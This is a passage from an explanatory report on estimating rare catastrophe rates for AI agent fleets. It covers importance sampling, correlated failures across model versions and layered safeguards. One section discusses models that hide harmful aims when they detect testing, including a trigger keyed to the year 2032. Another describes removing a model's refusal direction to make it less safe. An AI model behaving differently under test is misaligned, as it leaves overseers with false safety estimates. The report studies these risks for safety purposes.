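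The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. They also suggest running the forecast continuously during deployment, to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. That would help with gradual changes in use, but it would give little warning of a new kind of session in the fleet whose first failure was a catastrophe.

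### Measuring one query with a less safe model

Extrapolation starts from reliable elicitation probabilities, which are slow to get by sampling. Angell and colleagues showed how much a few samples can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The safety ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples.

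In their April 2026 paper, the researchers reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model, draw answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight across all the answers estimates the original model's probability of harm.

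Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 samples, the original has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers. The unsafe version would produce about 250, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 1 in 10,000.

The unsafe version has to resemble the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding the direction in which the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then partly removing it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They can also blend its token probabilities with the original's, or use the unsafe version only for the start of an answer. They choose the best combination with an automatic search on a tenth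 of the requests.

This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. But the comparison excluded every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. The method's accuracy was therefore checked only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, and the paper's smaller estimates, some near 10^-12, were not checked directly.

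One of those small estimates is an extreme example of the rewording effect mentioned earlier. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method put the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 × 10^-12. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a probability of 1.5 × 10^-3, about 300 million times higher. A tester who used only the original wording would have called the request safe.

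Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and found good agreement. This test is much easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second set is only a little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request in both.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe model, but they mix its raw token scores with the original model's in varying proportions. They measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. In their data, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rose. If a mixture with 50% of the original complied 10% of the time and one with 60% complied 1% of the time, extending the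 line would give a rate of one in a million for the original model.

On the small model Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and outperformed importance sampling. Each method had to distinguish requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries from requests that produced none. This test measures how well a method ranks requests, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately.

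Neither method makes a fleet's risk easy to measure yet. If a twentyfold saving held for whole sessions, the number of clean tests needed would fall from 60 million to 3 million. Whole sessions are harder to test than single answers, because the weights in importance sampling multiply over every step. If the original model were just 20% less likely than the unsafe one to take each of a session's 50 steps, the weight would be 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to longer conversations but tested only single answers. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters and depends on an AI judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, even a safe model would appear to have a risk of 10^-5.

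### One-in-a-billion outputs in small models

Researchers have worked on estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling since at least the 1950s. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem in models with only one to four layers. The models always chose their most likely token, so only the input was random. The paper estimated how often an input from a precisely defined distribution would make one particular token the most likely. The target probabilities ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5.

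Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods and found that importance sampling did better. It searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The other family examines the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare combinations of those numbers.

Each family of methods has a weakness that later work has tried to fix. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the input search often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. The best internal method splits the model's activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and when they aren't, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare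 events.

Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The method starts with a population of typical internal states and ranks them by how close they come to producing the target token. It discards the lowest-ranked states, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of 0.5^30, or about one in a billion. With a population of 1,000, this would take about 30,000 states instead of billions of samples. The estimate is only as good as the statistical model of typical states used to alter the copies.

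The newer method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. The heavier penalty for underestimates makes more sense for a catastrophe, since overestimating p wastes money on safeguards, while underestimating it may lead an operator to run a fleet that should have been stopped.

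These results come from tiny models and single tokens, which are very different from an agent's session. But they show that researchers can estimate probabilities near one in a billion and check the estimates against known values, which no test of a large model has done.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Researchers do this work because they worry that a model may notice that it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects that people are training or testing it. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

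Let h be the chance that the model does harm in a session that it believes to be real, and t the chance that it mistakes a test session for a real one. Testers would then estimate p as h × t, while the true risk at deployment is close to h. If the model mistakes one test session in 10,000 for a real one, the estimate is 10,000 times too low. A test result of 3 × 10^-8 per session would correspond to 3 × 10^-4 at deployment, or 6,000 catastrophes a day for the example fleet. A larger test or a better extrapolation would not correct this, because both would still be based on the model's behaviour under test.

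The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model that deliberately causes harm when it thinks it can should have a much higher rate of catastrophe, even in tests, than a harmless model that could cause one only by accident. The harmful model may mistake a test for a real opportunity. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to tell the two apart, provided the method can detect rates too low to measure by sampling.

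That is why the group wants to estimate the risk from the model's internal structure, without first finding an input that triggers the harm. In its simplest illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. The probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, if the features are independent, but one in 100 if they always switch on together. The group says its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in 2024. Hilton still argued in 2025 that looking inside the model was more promising than studying its outputs alone.

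### Testing a task step by step

When a harm takes several steps, testers can start an agent just before each step and see whether it completes that step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many of these tests an operator needs if the agent never completes a step in any of them. As in the earlier example of a multi-step harm, the number depends on whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start or leaves its progress intact.

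Let q again be the chance of passing each of k steps, and B the number of attempts. If the agent restarts after every failure, its chance of finishing is at most (B − k + 1) × q^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is at most the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, times q^k. The operator sets the bound that applies equal to the largest acceptable chance and solves for q. By the rule of three, the operator can rule out any higher risk with 95% confidence after about 3/q clean tests, divided equally among the steps.

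In the earlier example, a catastrophe took three steps and a session allowed 50 attempts. Suppose the operator wants to show that the risk per session is at most 5 × 10^-8.

| Kind of test | Bound on the chance per session | Largest acceptable q | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, agent restarts after a failure | 48 × q^3 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | about 3,000 |
| Single steps, agent keeps its progress | 19,600 × q^3 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | about 22,000 |
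| Whole sessions | none needed | none needed | 60 million |

Testing the steps separately reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of thousands. An agent that keeps its progress between attempts needs more tests than one that restarts, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts raises the number of tests by about 26% if the agent restarts and doubles it if the agent keeps its progress. For four steps, a million attempts and an acceptable chance of one in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, at 97.5% confidence, about 1,200 clean tests are enough if the agent restarts and about 16 million are needed if it keeps its progress.

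They applied the result to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. These 40 failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if the model restarts after every failure. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same tests support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts, so anyone who cites the tests as evidence of safety needs to know what the agent can save between attempts.

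Many agents fall between the two cases because they save their work only at certain points. Such an agent must get through each stretch of steps between save points without a failure. With enough attempts, it will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so testing those steps adds almost nothing. The best plan is to divide the tests equally among the steps in the stretches that remain hard.

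The savings depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of passing a step is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests can't check this. A real agent may arrive at a step with information that the testers didn't give it, or find a route that skips the step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from separate steps can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

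A hidden condition, such as a leaked master password that lets the agent pass every step, also breaks the assumption. About 3,000 clean tests would rule out such a condition only if it held in more than about one session in 1,000. The risk per session could therefore be 20,000 times the 5 × 10^-8 that the operator believed the tests had shown.

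## When failures share a cause

A shared cause is a fault that makes many actions fail together, such as a leaked master password. A fleet of agents may also run all its calls on the same model version with the same instructions and permissions, so a flaw in any of these affects every session at once. Failures with a shared cause are not independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the wrong chance of at least one catastrophe.

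The expected number stays at N times p however the failures are linked. What changes is how the catastrophes are spread over time:

expected number = chance of at least one × average number in the periods that have any

If failures come in clusters but their expected number stays the same, fewer periods have any failures, and those that do have more on average. The example fleet averages one catastrophe a day. If catastrophes are independent, 63% of days have at least one, and those days average 1.6. If they always came in groups of ten, and the groups struck independently, only 9.5% of days would have any, but those days would average 10.5.

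The effect is easy to calculate for two calls that each fail with probability p. The correlation ρ is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly their failures go together. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), so

chance of at least one = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

When p is 1%, the chance that at least one of the two calls fails is 1.99% if ρ is 0, about 1.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 1% if ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, neither call ever fails without the other.

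Real agents show the same pattern. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to a pair of agents. Both agents ran the same small model, and one handed its work to the other. One agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, at least one agent would have failed on 62% of the tasks, and both on 15%. In fact, at least one failed on 40%, and both failed on 36%.

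### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even someone who knows nothing about how failures are linked can put limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe:

largest single p ≤ chance of at least one ≤ Np

The lower limit holds because whenever the riskiest call fails, at least one call has failed. The upper limit holds because each period with a catastrophe adds at least one to the total, so the average number of catastrophes per period can't be smaller than the share of periods that have any. When Np is above 1, the upper limit is 100%.

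The chance reaches the lower limit when other calls fail only if the riskiest call also fails. If all calls have the same p, that means they all fail together or not at all. The chance reaches the upper limit when no period ever has more than one catastrophe. For a day of the example fleet, the limits are the one in a billion and 100% mentioned earlier, a range too wide to guide a decision. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out the same weakness for chains of agents that must all succeed. Without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed chance of overall success is zero once the average failure rate reaches one divided by the number of agents, or Np = 1 in the notation used here.

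The limits are more informative when Np is small, because the chance under independence is then very close to the upper limit. If p is one in a trillion, the fleet's daily Np is 0.1%, and independence gives 0.09995%. Dependence could lower that chance by a factor of up to a billion but could raise it only to 0.1%. Assuming independence is therefore a cautious way to calculate the chance of at least one failure, as long as the average p is right.

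### One flawed version in a hundred

Suppose one model version in 100 has a flaw that gives every call a p of 10^-7, and the other 99 carry no risk. The average p is still 10^-9. The example fleet runs one version, chosen at random, for a year of 365 billion calls.

If the version is flawed, the expected number of catastrophes in the year is 36,500, so at least one is practically certain. If the version is sound, there are none. The chance of at least one is therefore 1%, the chance that the version is flawed, compared with practically 100% if failures were independent. The expected number is still 1% of 36,500, or 365.

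The table shows what happens if the fleet divides the year's calls equally among several versions, each drawn independently.

| Versions used in the year | Calls per version | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 billion | 1% | 36,500 |
| 10 | 36.5 billion | 10% | 3,800 |
| 100 | 3.65 billion | 63% | 580 |

With ten versions, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^10, or 90%. With a hundred, it is 0.99^100, or 37%. This is the formula from the start, but p is now the one-in-100 chance that a version is flawed, and N is the number of versions, because versions behave independently of each other.

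The number of calls hardly matters here because a flawed version causes a catastrophe about once every 10 million calls, and the fleet makes that many in 14 minutes. Doubling the number of calls would leave the chance of a catastrophe over the year at 1%, but using a second version would almost double it. Switching to a new, independently drawn version every month would raise the chance to 11%, and switching every week would raise it to 41%.

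### A correlation of one in a hundred million

Real versions are unlikely to divide neatly into flawed and perfect ones. In a smoother model, p can take any value from 0 to 1 and follows a beta distribution, which statisticians often use for unknown probabilities. All N calls in the period share one value of p, called x, drawn from this distribution, and they fail independently once x is set. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

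The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a + b), and the correlation between the failures of two calls that share x is 1/(a + b + 1). When p and ρ are both tiny, a is therefore close to p/ρ and b is close to 1/ρ. The chance of no catastrophe then follows in three steps:

1. For a given x, the chance that all N calls go well is very nearly e^(−Nx).
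2. For small x, the density is very nearly proportional to x^(a−1) × e^(−bx). Multiplying it by e^(−Nx) only changes b to b + N.
3. The total area under x^(a−1) × e^(−cx) is proportional to c^(−a). The average of e^(−Nx) is therefore the ratio of two such areas, ((b + N)/b)^(−a).

Putting in the values of a and b gives

chance of none ≈ (1 + Nρ)^(−p/ρ)

For the example fleet, with an average p of one in a billion, the results are as follows.

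| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year | Average number in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 63% | practically 100% | 365 |
| 10^-9 | 50% | 99.7% | 366 |
| 10^-8 | 21% | 56% | 650 |
| 10^-7 | 4.5% | 10% | 3,660 |

A correlation (ρ) of 10^-8 between failures can matter when the chance that a single call fails (p) is even smaller, though most researchers would ignore a correlation of 0.01. If one call fails, the chance that another particular call fails rises from p to about p + ρ. With ρ at 10^-8 and p at 10^-9, any other call is then 11 times as likely to fail.

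Each call could also fail together with any of 365 billion others. If failures are independent, the average catastrophe happens in the same year as 365 others. If ρ is 10^-8, it happens in the same year as about 4,000 others, because most catastrophes are then concentrated in the few worst years.

Shared causes also make the chance of a catastrophe grow more slowly over time. With ρ at 10^-7, if all calls share one x, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise only from 10% over one year to 12% over ten. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that x is high, and if it is, a catastrophe would probably happen in the first year.

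### The same correlation with three different totals

The two-state model, in which one version in 100 is flawed, also has a correlation of almost exactly 10^-7, but it gives a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, compared with 10% in the beta-binomial model.

A third model has the same average p and the same correlation between any two calls as the first two, but gives a different answer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes agents that all share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If the fleet's calls behaved this way with ρ = 10^-7, they would be independent in all but one year in 10 million, and the chance of at least one failure in a year would be practically 100%.

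Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for groups of models answering the same question, the models' error rates and the correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often every model fails at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a small example with three agents that each succeed 60% of the time. Two sets of such agents can have the same correlation between every pair, yet the chance that at least one agent fails is 61% for one set and 67% for the other. If the agents failed independently, it would be 78%.

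They also show that more data may not help an analyst who has picked the wrong model. They simulated three agents whose dependence a standard model matched for every pair but not for all three together, and calculated a lower limit on the chance that all three succeed. The limit should have been correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in 36% of the simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because the extra data only narrowed the range around the wrong number. An analyst who fits a beta-binomial curve to a fleet's failures runs the same risk.

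It is more useful to ask how much of p comes from shared causes. Suppose that 99% of the fleet's average risk came from flaws in a version and 1% from independent accidents. The accidents alone would have a p of 10^-11, which gives 3.65 expected catastrophes a year and a 97% chance of at least one. The low yearly figures in the two models above therefore hold only if almost none of the risk is independent.

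### When nobody knows p

The same mathematics applies to a fleet that runs one version whose p is unknown. Even if its calls fail independently at a fixed rate, they are linked from the operator's point of view, because a catastrophe on Monday would raise the operator's estimate of the risk on Tuesday. An operator who thinks there is a 1% chance that p is 10^-7 and a 99% chance that it is zero should give a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe in the year, just as in the two-state model. The beta-binomial formula also applies, and it is the one Littlewood and Strigini use to forecast software failures before any failure-free record has built up.

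The correct method is to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe for each possible p and then average the results. Suppose an analyst thinks the fleet's p is equally likely to be any of five values.

| Possible p | Expected number in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-14 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 10^-13 | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 10^-12 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10^-11 | 3.7 | 97% |
| 10^-10 | 37 | practically 100% |
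| Average of the five | 8.1 | 46% |

The analyst's answer should be 46%, the average of the chances calculated for each possible value of p. Using the average p, 2.2 × 10^-11, would give 99.97%. The highest value supplies 90% of that average, but it can't push the chance of a catastrophe above 100%. Because the chance of at least one catastrophe rises more and more slowly as Np grows, averaging the chances gives a lower result than using the average p. Using the middle value, 10^-12, gives 31%, which is too low in this case.

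Over a single day the two methods nearly agree, at 2.1% and 2.2%, because Np is at most 0.1. Compounding 2.1% over 365 days gives 99.96%, which is wrong because it treats the fleet as having a new, unknown p each day. The correct method calculates the risk over the whole period for each possible p, then averages the results.

Uncertainty about how many versions are flawed can also link versions that would otherwise be independent. If the share of flawed versions is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, and a fleet that uses one version still has a 1% chance of having a flawed one. With a hundred versions, the chance of having at least one flawed version falls from 63% to 43%, because when the share is 2%, more than one of the hundred is likely to be flawed.

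### Fewer bad years but worse ones

The lower chance of at least one catastrophe is limited comfort, because the catastrophes are concentrated in fewer fleets. In the two-state model, 99 fleets in 100 have no catastrophes all year, and the remaining one has a hundred a day.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, state this as a theorem. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of its own random part and a share in a common shock. As the fleet grows, the random parts average out, but the shock remains. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in a fixed percentage of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If failures in the example fleet were independent, the worst 1% of years would average about 416 catastrophes, little more than the overall average of 365. In the two-state model, they would average 36,500. The paper's own parameters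 are illustrative rather than estimated from a real fleet, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

An operator can limit the damage from a flawed version by noticing the first catastrophe and stopping the fleet. If that takes an hour, the flawed version causes about four more. If the harm is slow to appear, as with a security flaw that attackers find eight months later, the fleet could cause some 24,000 catastrophes before anyone notices the first.

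The operator's choice between one version and many depends on the kind of harm. If a single catastrophe would be irreversible for everyone, one version is safer, with a 1% chance of catastrophe a year against 63% for a hundred versions. If the harm from each catastrophe adds to the last, the average harm is the same either way, but using many versions makes the damage easier to contain. With a hundred versions running side by side, a flawed one would handle 1% of the calls and cause about one catastrophe a day instead of a hundred.

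### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model share all their parameters, and the evidence that they also share failures is strong. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, both agents failed 90% of the tasks that either failed. The first agent's mistakes may have spoiled the second one's input, but the overlap was still more than 80% when two agents with the same model did the same task without seeing each other's work.

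The researchers then changed one agent's model and kept everything else the same. The overlap dropped to 74% with another model from the same company and 79% with one from a different company. Whether the new model came from the same company made no consistent difference. In a larger setup, two other agents ran the same model throughout and their overlap stayed at 83% to 85%, which suggests that the change of model caused the drop.

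Even separate training runs may not add much independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges trained from the same base model, differing only in their random starting point, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Models from different companies

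Buying models from several companies may not make their failures independent. Research on this question has grown quickly, and most results are discouraging.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

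The same researchers simulated a job market with real CVs in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The interviews bunch together in the same way as the fleet's catastrophes. The average number per applicant stays the same, but fewer applicants get at least one.

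Later studies cover newer models:

- Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judged 91% to 93% of answer pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For people, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.
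- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%.
- *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) used agents in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

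Part of the agreement could come from questions that are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. They also found that leading models and small open ones shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Mixing strong and weak models may therefore add more independence than mixing models from different companies, but it means relying partly on weaker models.

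Chen found that all 67 AI models in the study, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all of them would fail 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of the problems may be faulty, so that no model could get them right. Still, the excess suggests a common cause that pairwise correlations don't capture.

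These studies do not measure the fleet's ρ, because they gave every model the same question, whereas the fleet's calls mostly belong to different tasks. They also concern frequent errors, and catastrophes that occur once in a billion actions may not follow the same pattern. They do test whether versions count as independent draws in the two-state model, and versions probably don't. Suppose that flaws were correlated at 0.2 across versions, about the level that Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges built on small open models. If one version in 100 is flawed on average, a beta-binomial calculation puts the chance that at least one of ten versions is flawed at 5%, compared with 10% if versions were independent. For a hundred versions, the chance is 13% instead of 63%. The expected number of catastrophes stays the same, but they are more concentrated in years when many versions are flawed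 at once.

Correlations measured on common errors also can't be applied directly to rare ones, but the ratio of joint failures to the number expected under independence gives a sense of scale. If two of the fleet's calls failed together 7.7 times as often as independent calls would, as the three leading judges did, ρ would be 6.7 times p, or 6.7 × 10^-9. The beta-binomial formula then gives the fleet a 69% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. Nobody has measured that ratio for catastrophes.

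### What deployed systems show

There is much less evidence from agents in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated failure among agents built on one model as a concern, and the four repeated runs in Anthropic's review are a small documented case. The fullest survey of shared causes comes from the insurance industry, which has to know whether one event could bring claims from all its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that agents run on. Three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing services agents need.

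One change or flaw can reach every user of a product. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Researchers also discovered a vulnerability that could leak customers' data and that affected all agents on Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce. A shared setting or platform can thus expose agents that do quite different work for different companies to the same failure.

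Neither case was a catastrophe, and Trout and colleagues say that attacks able to hit agents everywhere, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, have so far appeared only as demonstrations. They also describe three things that make shared failures less likely. Each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways, many developers keep a backup from another provider, and developers replace much of the technology every few months. Frequent replacement limits how long a hidden flaw can last, though in the two-state model each new version could also introduce one.

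Insurers protect themselves by excluding some shared failures and capping most policies at tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues found nobody who systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same models, clouds or tools, and no research programme that models correlated failures across agent populations. Without such data, any value of ρ for real fleets is a guess.

An operator could look for shared causes in its own logs by counting a less serious kind of failure each day, such as an agent using a password it shouldn't. If the failures are independent, the variance of the daily counts equals their average. If failures on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the variance is about 1 + Nρ times the average, where N is the number of calls per day. With a billion calls a day and ρ at 10^-8, the variance is about 11 times the average, which a few months of counts would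 show clearly. The check works only for causes that come and go, such as a bad setting that someone corrects the next day. A flaw present in one version every day raises all the counts equally and leaves the variance equal to the average, so the operator would have to compare versions to find it.

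## When shared causes raise the risk

Shared causes raise the risk of catastrophe when several things have to fail together, either because an action must get past several safeguards or because harm becomes catastrophic only after many small failures at once. When a single failure is enough, shared causes lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, provided that p stays the same.

### Layered safeguards

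Operators often place several checks between an agent and the outside world. A filter may screen the agent's commands, a second model may review them, and a person may have to approve the riskiest ones. A harmful action then does damage only if every check misses it, so

p = (chance that a harmful action arises) × (chance that every check misses it)

Suppose each of three checks misses one harmful action in 1,000. If the checks fail independently, together they let through one in a billion. If they always fail together, they let through one in 1,000, the same as a single check. Correlation between calls doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, but correlation between checks can raise the per-action risk p, and with it the expected number, by a factor of up to a million in this example.

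The exact probability that every check misses is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate among the actions the first one missed, and so on. Multiplying the checks' overall miss rates instead assumes independence. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, treat such multiplication as an approximation for controls with separate effects, and call for a joint model when controls overlap. If nothing is known about how the checks are linked, the only safe upper limit is the lowest miss rate of any single check.

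### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long worked on this problem because reactors depend on backup pumps, valves and generators. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline for modelling shared failures to 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) strikes every component in the group at once, and the rest strike components independently. For two checks that each miss a share m of harmful actions,

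chance that both miss ≈ ((1 − β) × m)² + β × m

If m is one in 1,000 and β is 0.1, the independent part is 8.1 × 10^-7 and the shared part is 10^-4. Together, the two checks let through about one harmful action in 10,000, almost all because of shared failures. If they failed independently, they would let through one in a million.

Suppose one in a million of the example fleet's calls is a harmful action that the checks should stop, which makes 1,000 a day. The table assumes two checks and treats the calls as independent of each other.

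| Failures the two checks share | Harmful actions that get through | p per call | Expected catastrophes in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 10^-12 | 0.37 | 31% |
| A tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-10 | 37 | practically 100% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-9 | 365 | practically 100% |

In this model, a third check of the same kind hardly helps, because the chance that a shared cause defeats every check stays at one in 10,000. Three checks would let through as few as two in a billion only if β were about one in a million.

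The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, points out in its handbook for risk analysts that the beta-factor model recognises only failures of one component and failures of the whole group. Its own reactor models use the alpha-factor model, which also covers failures of some of the components. For a group of three, α1, α2 and α3 are the shares of failure events that strike exactly one, two or three components. If any one working component is enough, the chance that the whole group fails is

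(α1 × m)³ + 1.5 × (α1 × m) × (α2 × m) + α3 × m

Suppose 95% of failure events affect one check, 4% affect two and 1% affect all three. If each check misses one harmful action in 1,000 (m = 0.001), the three together miss about one in 100,000. Independent checks would miss only one in a billion, so the 1% of failure events that affect all three checks make the combined miss rate 10,000 times higher.

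Reactor engineers can estimate these shares from records. The NRC counted 341 shared failures from 1989 to 2021, and a preliminary review found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units, so components in separate units seem to be less closely linked. Parts can fail together because they share a design, maintenance or an environment. Even different machines can have a part in common. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Two AI safeguards from different suppliers could likewise depend on the same language model.

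The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful when data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for most people who deploy AI safeguards. These people can at least try several values of β and see how much p changes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly reliable programs would make an extremely reliable system.

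Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

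The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one was expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Students from both universities made the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. The students had made the same errors of reasoning. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first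 version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Voting still helped. The researchers' later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is less than a 20-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the expected group rate would have been about 0.000001, more than 30 times lower than the actual rate.

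### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, with acceptance tests that were too small, a program too short to allow much diversity, and students who followed no development standards. They also cited a UCLA study of six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

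Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make versions fail on the same input, which is what matters for a voting system. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

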